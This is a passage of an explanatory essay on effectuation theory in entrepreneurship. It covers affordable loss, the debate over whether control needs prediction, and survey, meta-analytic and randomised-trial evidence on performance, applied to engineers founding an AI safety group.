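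The labels depend on what founders believe about their situation when they act, and those beliefs can be wrong. Sarasvathy says that expert entrepreneurs therefore choose in advance which mistake they would rather make, much as a court that presumes innocence would rather free a guilty person than jail an innocent one. When in doubt, they treat the future as unpredictable. One of them gave her three reasons: trusting a bad forecast is expensive, someone who wrongly assumes that the future is unpredictable will soon find out, and predictable markets attract cleverer people with more money, whom he would rather not compete against.

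The last reason does not apply well to AI safety, because a founder who cares about the result should be pleased if a need is so predictable that cleverer and richer people come to meet it. The second reason depends on quick feedback, which a safety organisation may not get. The remaining reason, the harm from trusting a bad forecast, is a serious worry for anyone planning around AI timelines.

### Two rules for deciding

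The third step of the cycle contains a decision rule, and it is easiest to understand next to the causal rule it replaces. Suppose an action x could turn out in n ways, each with a probability p and a value v. The expected value of the action is

EV(x) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

and a causal founder picks the action for which this sum is largest. An effectual founder needs two other quantities: L(x), the worst loss the action could bring, and A, the most the founder is able and willing to lose. The rule is to keep an action only if

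L(x) ≤ A

and to drop it otherwise. When losses come in more than one kind, such as money and time, the action has to pass on each of them.

Sarasvathy (2006), in *The Affordable Loss Principle*, a teaching note, applies both rules to someone thinking of leaving a well-paid job to start a firm. In her version of the causal rule, the person should leave only if

pR − qI > S

where p is the chance of success, R the return if the firm succeeds, q the chance of failure (1 − p), I the investment lost if it fails, and S the value of the income from staying. In her example the person has $250,000 to invest and two years to give. Suppose, to complete the sum, that the job would pay $300,000 over those two years. If the firm has a one in four chance, R has to exceed $1.95 million to justify leaving. If the chance is one in ten, R has to exceed $5.25 million. Few people could say with confidence which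 of those chances is theirs.

The effectual founder in the note does not do the calculation. He is almost 40, his children will soon leave for college, and he has always wanted to be his own boss. At worst he will lose the $250,000 and be looking for a job in two years, and he decides he can accept that. A depends on the founder, so the same venture can be affordable for one founder and reckless for another, or for the same founder ten years earlier.

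Because the rule sets a ceiling, it differs from the minimax rule of decision theory, under which people choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. A founder following minimax would usually keep the job. Affordable loss allows every venture below the ceiling and doesn't rank them. Sarasvathy would have the founder pursue whichever venture partners commit to. She notes that a causal founder can also use the ceiling, by limiting the investment and then comparing expected values as usual.

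Investors using a related method, called real options, split an investment into stages and can abandon it after each one. This also limits the loss, but Sarasvathy points out that investors still have to estimate the final return before they start.

Sarasvathy's real example is Tom Fatjo, a Houston accountant whose neighbours challenged him to sort out their rubbish collection. In 1970 he borrowed $7,000 for a truck. For more than a year he got up at 4 a.m., collected rubbish for two hours, changed into a suit and went to the office. Then he gave up accounting to found Browning-Ferris, which became a billion-dollar waste company. The truck is a good example of affordable loss, because he kept his salary and could probably have repaid the loan from it. Sarasvathy, however, emphasises a sleepless night when Fatjo, terrified of failing, remembered promising himself that he would succeed in the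 business, "Whatever it takes!" She reads this as coming to terms with the worst case. It could equally be the opposite of affordable loss, since his promise set no limit on what he was willing to lose.

### Two projects for the two engineers

The rules can give different answers, and the difference may be large when timelines are involved. Suppose the two engineers, who can afford to lose $40,000 and six months, have narrowed their list to two projects.

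Project A, the research programme, takes three years and produces a method for checking what an AI system is really trying to do. If the decisive systems are at least three years away, the method is worth 100 units of whatever the engineers care about, such as reduced risk. If they arrive sooner, it is worth nothing. Project B, a pilot audit of one company's agent, costs $30,000, takes four months and is worth 30 units either way.

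Let p be the chance that three years remain. The expected value of Project A is 100 × p + 0 × (1 − p), or 100p, and the expected value of Project B is 30. Project A is therefore better if p is above 0.3.

| Chance that three years remain | Expected value of Project A | Expected value of Project B | Effect of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 30 | gains 20 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 30 | no difference |
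| 0.5 | 50 | 30 | gives up 20 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 30 | gives up 50 |

Under the affordable loss rule, the engineers ignore the first column. They could lose $30,000 and four months on Project B, which is within both limits. They could lose three years on Project A, six times their time limit, so they drop it. They would make the same choice if p were 0.1 or 0.99.

This spares them an argument about timelines that they might never settle. If p is 0.1, it also saves them from a bad choice. But if p is 0.8, they have given up 50 expected units, more than the whole value of the audit, to avoid making a forecast. (Whether they have really avoided one is a separate question, since somebody had to decide that the audit is worth 30.)

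To apply the causal rule, the engineers only need to know whether p is above 0.3, so a rough forecast can be enough. If one thinks the chance is 0.5 and the other thinks it is 0.9, they disagree widely about the future of AI but should still both choose Project A. They have a serious problem only if their honest range runs from well below 0.3 to well above it.

They could also change the projects. Sarasvathy expects founders to look for ways of pursuing an idea within the means they can gather, and the engineers may be able to start Project A with less money. Suppose they could spend the first four months and $30,000 on a demonstration, then continue only if a funder paid for the rest, including their salaries. The most they could lose before a funder stepped in would then be the same as for the audit. If p is 0.8 and there is an even chance of finding a funder, the expected value is 0.5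 × 80, or 40 units, compared with 30 for the audit. At that p, the staged version is better as long as the chance of funding is above 37.5%. Before spending the $30,000, the engineers can ask a funder what it would take to get a commitment, though nobody can tell them how many years remain.

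## Can a founder control the future without predicting it?

Sarasvathy argues that, to the extent founders work with things they already control, they do not need to predict the future. Her simplest example is always carrying an umbrella instead of predicting rain, but even that relies on a few beliefs about the future.

### What the umbrella replaces

The owner expects the umbrella to open and keep the rain off. The owner also believes that carrying it is less trouble than getting wet, and that it rains fairly often, since nobody in a desert would carry an umbrella every day.

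Suppose that carrying an umbrella causes 1 unit of annoyance, that a soaking causes 20, and that p is the chance of rain. Carrying it makes sense when 20p is greater than 1, or when p is above 5%. Someone who lives in Manchester can be confident that p is above 5% without checking the forecast, and would make the same choice at 10% or 90%. A very crude belief about rain is good enough, though the owner still needs one. If the umbrella were as heavy as a suitcase and carrying it caused 10 units of annoyance, the threshold would be 50%, and the owner would want the forecast again.

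Sarasvathy anticipates part of this objection, that anyone who looks at an umbrella already predicts what it will do. She answers that people can also think of using it as a walking stick, a basket or a weapon, and that it might give a founder an idea for an insurance or golf business. This explains how someone can start from means without a fixed goal, but it doesn't show that they can do without predictions, because a person who leans on an umbrella expects it to bear their weight.

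Some of the disagreement is about the word "prediction". Sarasvathy accepts that knowledge of the past and present, including scientific knowledge, is useful, but she objects to forecasts of futures that people have yet to make. Few people would call it a forecast when an engineer expects a familiar piece of software to run.

The umbrella protects its owner from the weather without changing it, much as a limit on losses protects a founder whose venture fails. But Sarasvathy believes that founders can also shape events, and traffic lights are her better example of this. She learned to drive in India, where the daily commute in a city like Mumbai could border on Knightian uncertainty, and on a visit to Germany she was astonished by how predictable traffic lights made the roads. The lights work only as far as drivers commit to obeying them. Similarly, when a customer signs a contract, the founder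 no longer has to guess whether that customer will buy.

A driver who goes through a green light is predicting that the cross traffic will stop. Sarasvathy herself writes that commitments can sometimes turn uncertainties into "reliable predictions". On this account, partners give a founder better predictions. One of the experts she studied warned against believing people even about their own future actions. A partner who has paid a deposit is easier to believe, because backing out would now cost them money.

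### No forecasts, fewer forecasts or shorter ones

Supporters of effectuation could mean that founders need no forecasts, that they need fewer, or that short-range forecasts are enough. Some have made the first claim, which is the strongest. Dew and Sarasvathy wrote in a 2009 paper that entrepreneurs who decide by affordable loss "do not need to depend on any predictions" (quoted in Rapp, Olbrich and Packard, 2025, *A logic of entrepreneurial action without judgment*).

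Arend, Sarooghi and Burkemper (2015), in *Effectuation as Ineffectual*, object that control requires prediction. They argue that nobody would say a driver controls a car unless the driver is constantly and accurately predicting where it is going. They think Sarasvathy should say so if she means only that founders can foresee the immediate results of using what they have. They also note that her experts wanted to learn about demand by acting, and that an experiment tests a prediction. The founder who said he would "just go sell it" at least expected to learn something from customers' reactions.

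How much a founder can afford to lose is an estimate that depends on future events, even though affordable loss looks like the principle that needs forecasts least because founders can check their bank balances today. Rapp and colleagues imagine a founder who decides that $20,000 is affordable and spends it. Soon afterwards, a parent needs expensive medical treatment, hail damages the founder's house, or a better venture comes along. Any of these could make the founder regret spending the money.

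The founder also has to estimate the size of the loss. Arend and colleagues observe that a founder can limit the first investment but can't cap the losses from a later lawsuit over a faulty product or negligence. To apply the rule L(x) ≤ A, the founder therefore has to estimate both the worst loss, L(x), and the most they can afford to lose, A.

Sarasvathy has a partial answer. Her experts suggest investing as close to nothing as possible at first, perhaps only a little time, which she thinks everyone can afford to lose. This makes a mistake about A less likely to matter. It helps less with L(x), since two weeks of careless work can still lead to a lawsuit. She also says founders who worry about what they give up by starting a venture should ask what they give up by not starting one. The question is fair, but answering it requires comparing two uncertain futures.

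Her argument does support the claim that founders need fewer forecasts. The affordable-loss test requires two estimates, L(x) and A, whereas calculating an expected return requires a probability and a value for every outcome. The two estimates also tend to concern nearer and more familiar things, such as a family's finances over the next year.

Short-range forecasts may be enough for two engineers deciding whether they can afford a four-month audit, but not for choosing between the audit and a three-year research programme, because the programme's value depends on what happens after it ends. Engineers who refuse to look that far ahead will tend to choose short projects, and so act much like people who are confident that little time remains, without having asked themselves whether they believe it.

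### Choosing which mistake to make

When in doubt, Sarasvathy's experts treat the future as unpredictable. Whether that is wise depends on how likely they are to be wrong, and on whether it does more harm to treat a predictable future as unpredictable or the reverse.

Let q be the chance that the situation is predictable enough for a forecast to be useful. Let M be the cost of trusting a forecast when the situation is unpredictable, and N the cost of ignoring a forecast that would have helped. The founder should ignore the forecast when

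(1 − q) × M > q × N

Suppose that trusting a wrong forecast would cost the founder $100,000, because they would build something nobody wants. Ignoring a correct one would cost $20,000, because they would spend a few weeks learning by trial what they could have read in a report. The founder should ignore the forecast unless q, the probability that it is right, is above 100/120, or about 83%. If the costs were reversed, the founder should trust the forecast whenever q is above about 17%.

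The second case is likely when founders can't make up lost time. Suppose a government announces that it will start requiring independent tests of AI models in two years, and training testers takes 18 months. If a founder dismisses the announcement and learns a year later that the government meant it, their testers will be ready six months late. If the founder instead trains testers right away and the requirement never comes, those testers can probably do other useful work.

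Planning can help in ordinary business too. Arend and colleagues cite research in which it helped new firms persist and survive. They add that founders need a written plan to get finance from many sources.

The comparison with courts is also limited, because a court has to treat all defendants alike, while a founder can choose a different presumption for each decision. A founder might sensibly distrust a forecast of which alignment problem will matter most in five years but trust a forecast of how long a visa will take.

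### The dispute in the *Academy of Management Review*

The objection about the driver was part of a broader attack that Arend and colleagues published in October 2015 in the *Academy of Management Review*, which had introduced effectuation in 2001. They used their own checklist to judge whether effectuation builds on observation and earlier research, whether it explains anything, and whether tests and practical use have established it. They thought it fell short on most points but believed researchers could improve it.

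Critics of effectuation object that the theory leaves out rivals. Even in an uncertain market, a new firm survives only if customers prefer what it offers to the alternatives. The critics also object that Sarasvathy and her co-authors assume, without explaining why, that what a founder and partners build will be worth more than it costs. This matters to safety organisations because committed partners can build something nobody needs.

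Arend and colleagues also call the theory circular. They argue that a founder with few resources and an unpredictable future can rationally respond only by gathering information, staying flexible, conserving resources and looking for more. The theory's principles recommend roughly the same things, so no observation could prove it wrong. They nevertheless think some of its advice, such as not planning and ignoring competitors, is dangerous for most entrepreneurs, whose situations are more predictable. The two criticisms are compatible, but if both are right, a founder's hardest problem is working out whether their own situation is unpredictable enough for the advice to apply.

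The journal printed four replies in July 2016. In *Response to Arend, Sarooghi, and Burkemper (2015)*, Read, Sarasvathy and colleagues (2016) accused the critics of attacking a straw man. They said the checklist came from positivism, which they associated with testing theories against a world of stable states. Effectuation, they said, belongs to pragmatism and treats the world as something people are still making. Pragmatists would ask whether, when and to whom effectuation is useful, instead of whether it is true. They also listed 85 works that the critics hadn't cited, which made up 77% of the literature they considered relevant.

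A long reading list doesn't answer the objection about the driver. Even if effectuation is defended as useful, someone still has to test whether founders who use it do better than they would have otherwise.

More helpfully, Read and colleagues concede in their reply that researchers, themselves included, seem to have confused control as a strategy with control as an outcome. A driver with both hands on the wheel has control in the first sense, but needs to know how the car responds to get where they want to go. Similarly, a founder can decide to call three contacts on Tuesday without forecasting much, but needs some idea of cause and effect to believe that the calls will lead to a successful venture. The gap between the two kinds of control can be especially wide in AI safety, where a small group may have complete control over how it tests a model and none over whether the developer acts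 on the results.

Gupta, Chiles and McMullen (2016), in *A Process Perspective on Evaluating and Conducting Effectual Entrepreneurship Research*, argue that the critics made a category mistake. They distinguish variance theories, which explain differences in an outcome by differences in its causes, from process theories, which explain how events unfold over time. Effectuation began as a process theory, they argue, and the word "process" or "processes" appears more than 90 times in the 2001 article. Their reply also raises a problem for supporters, because none of the 11 empirical studies from 1998 to 2009 that Perry and colleagues had found used the methods of process research, such as collecting detailed records of events as they unfolded.

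This defence may protect effectuation as a description of how ventures come about, but it is less helpful to someone choosing a method. That person wants to know whether effectuation leads to better results than planning, which is a question about variance.

The critics, Arend, Sarooghi and Burkemper (2016), answered all four replies in the same issue with *Effectuation, Not Being Pragmatic or Process Theorizing, Remains Ineffectual*, and said that they refuted "every point". They also summarised the other two replies. Reuber, Fischer and Coviello argued that theories evolve, so critics should ask whether a theory's concepts are becoming stable, and that pragmatists should pay more attention to habit. Garud and Gehman defended effectuation as "performative", meaning that a theory can help to bring about what it describes.

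Arend and colleagues replied that pragmatism had split into 13 versions more than a century ago, and that none of the defenders had named an alternative standard and shown that effectuation met it. They answered the word count by pointing out that their own critique had mentioned "process" 94 times. Their strongest point is the one about standards, because a theory that fails one test should be able to pass another.

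They also raised a new objection, that expertise should reduce the uncertainty an entrepreneur faces, so experts should need effectuation less than beginners do, yet experts are supposed to use it more. The objection is clever but not decisive, because someone who has started seven companies may have learned how often forecasts fail without getting better at forecasting how the eighth will do.

### How much can founders really shape?

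Even founders who know how to control a venture may lack the means to do so. Kitching and Rouse, in *Contesting Effectuation Theory*, agree with Arend and colleagues that control requires prediction. They mainly object that effectuation researchers give founders "excessive powers of agency" by reducing the creation of a venture to a way of making decisions. They want researchers to explain how cultural norms and social structures such as class, gender, race and markets affect what a founder can do.

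They use class as an example and show how it bears on all five principles. Family background affects a founder's education, skills and savings, which are part of the bird in hand. It also affects how much the founder is willing to invest, whom they are likely to meet and whether they can take advantage of a surprise. All of this affects how far they can shape the future with partners. Norms also influence whether other people regard someone as a legitimate founder.

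Two equally skilled engineers who want to test AI models may have different chances of finding a partner. One might live in San Francisco, have a year's savings and share a house with an employee of an AI company. The other might live in Lagos, support two parents and need a visa to attend most of the field's conferences. Both can reason in the same way, starting with what they have and asking people to commit, but the first may find a partner within a week, while the second may ask for months and find nobody.

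Sarasvathy has not entirely overlooked this. Kitching and Rouse quote an early paper in which she describes the entrepreneur as arriving "in the middle of a drama already in progress", but they object that her theory makes too little use of the observation. Their objection seems right as a criticism of how well effectuation explains why some ventures appear and others don't. It weakens the practical advice less, because founders with very little can still begin with what they have.

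The advice is misleading when it becomes a promise of success. Read and colleagues write that long experience may lead someone to believe that "ALL people can cocreate successful ventures" using only what they control and the partners who join them. They don't say that this belief is correct, but a reader could easily conclude that it is.

Kitching and Rouse are less convincing when they argue that founders can't use causal and effectual logic at the same time because the world as a whole can't be both predictable and unpredictable. Founders can predict some parts of it and not others. They may know next year's rent but have no idea who their customers will be. Kitching and Rouse also knew of no empirical study of new ventures that explicitly adopted their approach, so nobody had yet shown that it explains more.

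### Smaller predictions

Rapp and colleagues try to reconcile effectuation with a rival account of how entrepreneurs act under Knightian uncertainty. Supporters of that account, who draw on Frank Knight and the economist Ludwig von Mises, say that entrepreneurs exercise judgement, which roughly means deciding how to use resources when nobody can know the odds. In 2013 Sarasvathy and Dew argued that entrepreneurship could proceed "without judgment", partly in response to a definition that counted a decision as judgement only if it turned out well. Rapp and colleagues agree that the definition is bad, but say that judgement theorists generally use others.

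They then look for judgement in each part of the effectual process. Founders have to judge which of their skills are still good, which contacts would help, whether a willing partner is worth having, and whether a surprise is an opportunity or a distraction.

Rapp and colleagues discuss the Post-it note, which Sarasvathy and Dew had used to illustrate entrepreneurship without judgement. A scientist at 3M had accidentally made a glue that wasn't sticky enough, and a colleague later used it to keep bookmarks in his hymnal. The product failed when 3M launched it in 1977. The next year the company gave out large numbers of samples in Boise, Idaho, and 90% of the people who tried them said they would buy the notes. By 1980 3M was selling them across the United States. Rapp and colleagues point out that managers could have concluded from the first launch that nobody wanted the notes. Instead they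 judged that customers needed to try them first, and they tested that belief with the samples.

Rapp and colleagues conclude that effectuation is a form of judgement, made up of smaller and more cautious predictions than causal planning requires. Effectuation is judgement almost by definition here, because they use the term to cover all intentional action. Their point about smaller predictions is more useful, and it fits the umbrella and affordable loss better than the claim that founders need no predictions. Small predictions are also easier to check. An engineer who expects a contact to lend a colleague by March will know in April whether that was right.

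## Do ventures run this way perform better?

Researchers have to compare many ventures to find out whether effectual ones do better than planned ones, because arguments about prediction can't settle the question. Recording a founder thinking aloud takes hours, so they needed a quicker way to tell how effectual a founder was.

### From a way of thinking to a questionnaire

Chandler, DeTienne and colleagues (2011), in *Causation and effectuation processes*, developed a questionnaire for this purpose. They interviewed 35 entrepreneurs by phone to learn how they describe starting a firm, then wrote 17 statements for founders to agree or disagree with on a five-point scale. Nine described causal logic, such as choosing the long-run opportunities that promised the best returns. Eight described effectual logic, such as letting the business evolve as opportunities emerged.

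If effectuation is a single way of thinking, founders who agree with one effectual statement should tend to agree with the others. Chandler and colleagues tested this on 111 founders of young firms that made electrical and medical instruments. Founders who agreed with one causal statement mostly agreed with the others, but the effectual statements split into several groups. The researchers therefore divided effectuation into four scales: experimentation, affordable loss, flexibility and pre-commitments (agreements that customers or suppliers make in advance). Among 196 young plastics and software firms, scores on these scales were barely correlated. The table shows the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

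| | Causal logic | Flexibility | Experimentation | Affordable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | 0.21 | | | |
| Experimentation | 0.06 | 0.13 | | |
| Affordable loss | 0.20 | 0.31 | −0.07 | |
| Pre-commitments | 0.39 | 0.11 | −0.03 | 0.03 |

Even the two most closely related effectual scales, flexibility and affordable loss, share only about 9% of their variation (0.306² ≈ 0.09). Whether a founder limits losses is almost no help in predicting whether that founder tries out several products or signs up customers early. Pre-commitments are more closely related to causal planning than to the other parts of effectuation. Chandler and colleagues explain that a founder with a settled product and a list of likely buyers also has good reason to seek agreements in advance, so they count pre-commitments as part of both effectuation and causal planning.

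Chandler and colleagues concluded that effectuation is a "formative" construct, meaning that its parts add up to the whole without having to resemble one another. A decathlete's total score similarly combines javelin and running, though a good javelin thrower may be a poor runner. However, a model with only separate habits and no overall effectuation fitted the data just as well. They kept the overall concept partly because Sarasvathy had made a persuasive theoretical case for it. That was reasonable for a young theory, but their results give founders little reason to treat the principles as a package. Averaging the principles into one score may also hide that one helps and another hurts.

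The scales also measure some of the principles loosely. None directly measures whether founders began with the means they had. Founders score points on the experimentation scale if their product ended up very different from their first idea, but this would also be true of a careful planner whose plan failed.

According to the theory, founders rely more on effectual logic when the future is uncertain. In the second sample, founders who reported more uncertainty did less causal planning and more experimenting, as predicted, but they also had somewhat fewer pre-commitments. That last result may count against the theory, or it may support it, because signing up customers is supposed to make the future more certain. The survey was taken at one moment, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

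Even so, the questionnaire is one of the most used measures in effectuation research, according to Osuigwe (2025) in *Effectual flexibility and venture performance*, which cites a 2020 paper by McKelvie and colleagues.

Grégoire and Cherchem (2019), in *A structured literature review and suggestions for future effectuation research*, reviewed 101 articles and found problems beyond any one scale. Researchers called effectuation a logic, a process, an approach or a set of heuristics, sometimes within the same paper. Some defined it as a way of making decisions but then asked founders about their behaviour. Many explained why effectuation should have some effect but never tested the explanation. Grégoire and Cherchem worry that the term is close to becoming a "catch-all potpourri" for anything creative or collaborative. They want researchers to look for concrete actions suited to each industry.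 For example, a researcher studying a group that tests AI models might count the features it added to a test because a partner asked for them.

### Pooling the studies

*A meta-analytic review of effectuation and venture performance* (Read, Song and Smit, 2009) combined the results of studies from the *Journal of Business Venturing* with data on 9,897 new ventures. Three of the principles were associated with better performance: starting from means, working with partners and making use of surprises. Affordable loss had no significant relationship with performance, which Grégoire and Cherchem attribute to the small number of relevant studies. The review had no evidence on the pilot-in-the-plane principle.

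None of the underlying studies was designed to test effectuation. Read and colleagues searched older research for variables that resembled its principles. For partnerships, *Get It Together!* (Smolka, Verheul and colleagues, 2018) lists variables including the number of alliances a firm had, the presence of outsiders on its board and its reliance on outside technology. A firm that planned everything from the start could score well on all three.

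The evidence on means has a more serious weakness. Knowledge, experience and contacts would help almost any founder, including one who follows a detailed plan. Ventures with more means may therefore do better even if starting from means has no advantage over starting from a goal. Grégoire and Cherchem add that more general resources were also associated with better performance in the meta-analysis, so the benefit was not specific to the means effectuation emphasises.

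Later meta-analyses could draw on studies designed to measure effectuation. Chen, Liu and Chen (2021), in *The effectiveness of effectuation*, found that effectuation was generally associated with better firm performance. The association was stronger in high-tech industries and emerging countries, which fits the theory if those settings are less predictable. But it was also stronger in older firms, whereas Sarasvathy argues that effectual logic is most useful when a venture is starting.

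Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) combined 31 studies with 11,600 observations in *The impact of decision-making styles (effectuation logic and causation logic)*. Both logics were associated with better performance, effectuation only slightly more strongly, which is weak support for choosing one over the other. The strength of the links also varied with the industry, the country's level of development, the firm's size and age, and how researchers measured performance.

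In a sample this large, even a small correlation can be statistically significant. If the 11,600 observations formed a single random sample, a correlation of 0.02 would pass the usual significance test. Pooling the studies also can't remove a flaw they share. If every survey overstates the benefit of effectuation, the pooled estimate will be precise but too high.

### Planning and improvising together

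Smolka and colleagues asked whether founders do better when they use both logics. They used 2011 survey data on 1,453 university students in 25 countries who were already running businesses. These founders were 31 on average. About half had no employees, and median annual sales were around €12,500. They had far less experience than Sarasvathy's experts, but their businesses were probably closer in size to a new AI safety group.

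The students used a version of Chandler and colleagues' scales to rate how they had founded their business. They also rated its sales, market share and profit against competitors'. The table shows how each approach related to performance after Smolka and colleagues adjusted for factors such as the founder's age, experience and working hours and the firm's size. A coefficient of 0.23 means that founders one standard deviation above average on that approach rated their performance 0.23 standard deviations higher.

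| Founder's approach | Link with performance |
|---|---|
| Causal logic | 0.23 |
| Effectual logic, all parts combined | 0.12 |
| Pre-commitments | 0.13 |
| Flexibility | 0.10 |
| Experimentation | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Affordable loss | −0.06 |

Causal logic had almost twice the effect on performance that effectual logic had. The parts of the combined effectual score also related differently to performance, as the earlier correlations suggested they might. Pre-commitments and flexibility were associated with better performance, experimentation made no clear difference, and founders who took more care to limit their losses did slightly worse.

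The two logics also reinforced each other. If C is a founder's score for causal logic and E the score for effectual logic, both in standard deviations from the average, the results are roughly

performance ≈ 0.23C + 0.12E + 0.09CE

The last term means that the value of being effectual depends on how much the founder plans. Each extra standard deviation of effectual logic goes with an improvement of about 0.21 (0.12 + 0.09) for founders one standard deviation above average on causal logic, but only about 0.03 (0.12 − 0.09) for those one standard deviation below.

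Experimentation accounts for most of this. By itself it had no clear link with performance, but it had one when founders also planned. Smolka and colleagues give the example of an entrepreneur who has a production schedule for the coming year but changes the product's main features in response to customers. The two engineers could fix a budget and a finishing date for their audit while letting the company's head of security change what the audit covers. Most founders in the survey reported a mixture of this kind. That is hard to reconcile with Kitching and Rouse's claim that nobody can use both logics at once.

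Smolka and colleagues also sorted 1,999 founders into three groups by the gap between their effectual and causal scores. About 74% were balanced, 20% mainly effectual and 7% mainly causal. The mainly effectual founders did worse than the balanced ones, while the mainly causal founders did about as well. The survey is therefore stronger evidence for adding planning to a mainly effectual approach than for adding improvisation to a mainly causal one. But the mainly causal group had only about 136 people, so the comparison could easily have missed a small disadvantage for them. The balanced group also included founders who did equally little of both.

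### Counting the failures

The poor result for affordable loss is weaker evidence against the principle than it looks. Smolka and colleagues suggest that the principle helps people avoid losses and try again, which doesn't necessarily make any particular business more successful. They also cite research in which firms that committed more resources performed better.

Their survey could not have detected the main benefit of affordable loss anyway, because it covered only businesses that were still running. Suppose 100 cautious founders invest $20,000 each and 100 bold founders invest $200,000 each. Seventy businesses in each group fail, and the bold survivors earn twice as much as the cautious ones. A survey of the survivors would link caution to lower earnings but miss the failed businesses, which cost the cautious founders $1.4 million in total and the bold founders $14 million. Whether the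 bold strategy was worthwhile depends on how the extra earnings compare with the extra losses.

Wiltbank, Read and colleagues (2009), in *Prediction and control under uncertainty*, counted failures as well as successes. They studied 121 angel investors, wealthy people who put their own money into young companies. These investors had made 1,038 investments and reported the outcomes of the 414 that had ended. Of these, 64% lost money and 20% were "homeruns", with returns of more than 100% a year.

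Wiltbank and colleagues, who included Sarasvathy, measured separately how much each investor emphasised prediction and non-predictive control. Those who emphasised control had fewer losing investments and no fewer successes. Those who emphasised prediction put more money into each venture but did not have more homeruns. The researchers had expected them to, because some of their forecasts would turn out to be right.

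This is the most encouraging result for effectuation among the studies here, because it suggests that investors can reduce failures without giving up successes. But it is hard to apply to founders. The investors had made between eight and nine investments each on average, so they could lose money on most of them and still do well overall, while a founder usually has one venture at a time. The investors also chose which ventures to back before advising them, so those who emphasised control may have had fewer failures because they picked different companies. In that case, the result would be little guide to running any particular company. Also, about 60% of the investments had not yet ended.

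### Founders who grade themselves

In many of these surveys, the same person describes how the venture began and rates how well it is doing, and some people give high marks to everything. If this tendency accounts for a fifth of the variation in each set of answers, the survey will show a correlation of 0.2 between effectuation and performance even if the two are otherwise unrelated. That is larger than most of the links that Smolka and colleagues found.

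In the survey by Smolka and colleagues, the effectual and causal scores had a correlation of 0.58. Founders may use the two logics together, but a habit of agreeing with statements would also produce this correlation. They ran statistical checks and concluded that such bias was not a major concern. Their finding that the logics reinforce each other is also somewhat more reliable than the others, because a tendency to answer positively would not easily produce it.

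Yang, Gabrielsson and colleagues (2025), in *Turning decision-making logic into international performance among SMEs*, did more to check their respondents' answers. Their survey, which ended in 2017, covered 489 small and medium-sized firms in China, Finland and New Zealand that sold abroad. In some firms a second person also answered, and for the Finnish firms they obtained later accounting data on profit margins and return on capital. Both checks gave results similar to those from the original answers.

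Yang and colleagues found that both logics were associated with better performance abroad. They also tested whether effectual firms do better because they are more inventive and active in finding and keeping foreign customers. Grégoire and Cherchem had complained that researchers seldom test such explanations. The total link between effectual logic and performance was 0.269, of which 0.153 ran through this kind of marketing. Yang and colleagues conclude that marketing accounts for the whole effect, because the remaining 0.116 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. That conclusion is a little too strong, since the remainder is 43% of the total.

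Osuigwe's survey of 685 South African ventures adds less evidence. It found that more flexible founders were more satisfied with their ventures' performance, but flexibility explained only about 4% of the differences in satisfaction (0.195² ≈ 0.04). It also reports the main effect as −0.257 in one analysis and +0.259 in another, but describes both as positive.

Even accurate performance figures would not show that effectuation caused the performance. A business that is doing well finds it easier to get customers to commit in advance, and it can afford to pay someone to write plans. A well-connected founder may have more partners and more sales without one causing the other. Smolka and colleagues controlled for work experience and previous ventures but not for contacts or ability. They also asked founders to recall how they had started businesses that were about five years old on average,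 and founders who know how their business turned out may remember its beginning differently. Randomised trials can deal with much of this by assigning founders at random to learn one method or another.

### Commercial success and safety

All of these studies measured commercial success, and an AI safety organisation can succeed commercially without making AI any safer. A company that tests AI models might do better on the measures in Smolka and colleagues' survey, such as sales, market share and profit, by making its tests easier to pass. An organisation might also lose market share because another group has found a better way to do the same work, which a founder who cares about safety should welcome.

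The result for pre-commitments is especially hard to apply to AI safety. It was the strongest effectual result in Smolka and colleagues' survey, but a customer who agrees in advance to buy something has already contributed to sales. The approach therefore partly overlaps with the measure of success, which need not be the case there.

The angel investors' lower failure rate may be more relevant, because a safety group that runs out of money can't finish its research. If effectuation helps organisations survive, it could be valuable to a founder whose project is worth continuing, though it would also help a useless project survive.

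## What happens when founders are assigned a method at random?

When a computer assigns founders to methods at random, the groups should start out alike on average, so a later gap too large to be chance must come from the training. Only two completed randomised trials appear to have tested training in effectuation itself. Innovation Growth Lab's database of such experiments lists a planned series on teaching effectuation to novices, but gives no results.

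*The Effectiveness of the Effectuation Approach on Opportunity Identification and Pursuit* (2021) reports the smaller trial, in which 43 small-business owners in Uganda took one of two courses. One taught them to look for opportunities by starting from their means. The other was creativity training, which encourages brainstorming and connecting distant ideas. Both courses helped, but the owners who learned effectuation had larger increases in the number of opportunities they identified and the number they pursued.

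Creativity training is a strong alternative, so this is a harder test than a comparison with no course. But with 43 owners, a few unusually energetic people could change the result, and a count of opportunities doesn't show whether any made money. The course also concentrated on one principle, bird in hand. People who start from what they already have tend to think of things they could begin next week, which may be why those who took the course pursued more opportunities. A founder who already has several AI safety projects in mind has a different problem, which is knowing when to give one up.

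### Effectuation against the scientific approach

The second trial is more helpful on that question. In a doctoral thesis at Bocconi University, *Essays on predictive and non-predictive strategies*, Messinese (2022) compared effectuation with the scientific approach. Founders using the scientific approach write down a theory of why the business should work, derive predictions that could turn out to be false, and test them. They use the results to decide whether to continue, pivot or stop.

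One founder who learned the scientific approach wanted to open an online shop, Talia, for sustainable clothes from small Italian brands. Her theory was that young women would look for such clothes online because they worried about the climate, that they would distrust the big retailers' green labels, and that small brands would want another place to sell. She interviewed brands, surveyed shoppers and ran A/B tests, which compare how different people respond to different versions of an offer. She gave up the idea after finding that shoppers searched less and trusted the big retailers more than she had expected, and that many of the brands had already paid for their own websites and did not want to sell on hers.

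A founder who learned effectuation wanted to make tailored swimwear under the name Kora. She decided how much money and time she could lose, then talked her aunt, a dressmaker, into sewing the first pieces. After a tough negotiation, an influencer agreed to promote the collection and join the venture. Her aunt and the influencer had committed to Kora, but customers didn't buy the collection, and some were harsh about it. The founder carried on because she had not reached her limit, and Kora was still operating when Messinese wrote.

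Messinese recruited 308 early-stage Italian start-ups in 2020. A computer assigned 105 to effectuation, 102 to the scientific approach and 101 to a control group. All three groups had eight online sessions, 24 hours in total, and about 70% of the material was the same. This shared material covered customer interviews, surveys, simple prototypes and the business model canvas, a one-page chart of how a company is supposed to work. The control group learned to use these tools but could interpret the results however they liked.

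The difference was clearest in the fifth session, on feedback. Instructors taught the scientific group to set a pass mark before running a test, so that they couldn't move it afterwards. Instructors taught the effectual group to ask whether the person giving feedback might join the venture, and to weigh bad news against their affordable loss.

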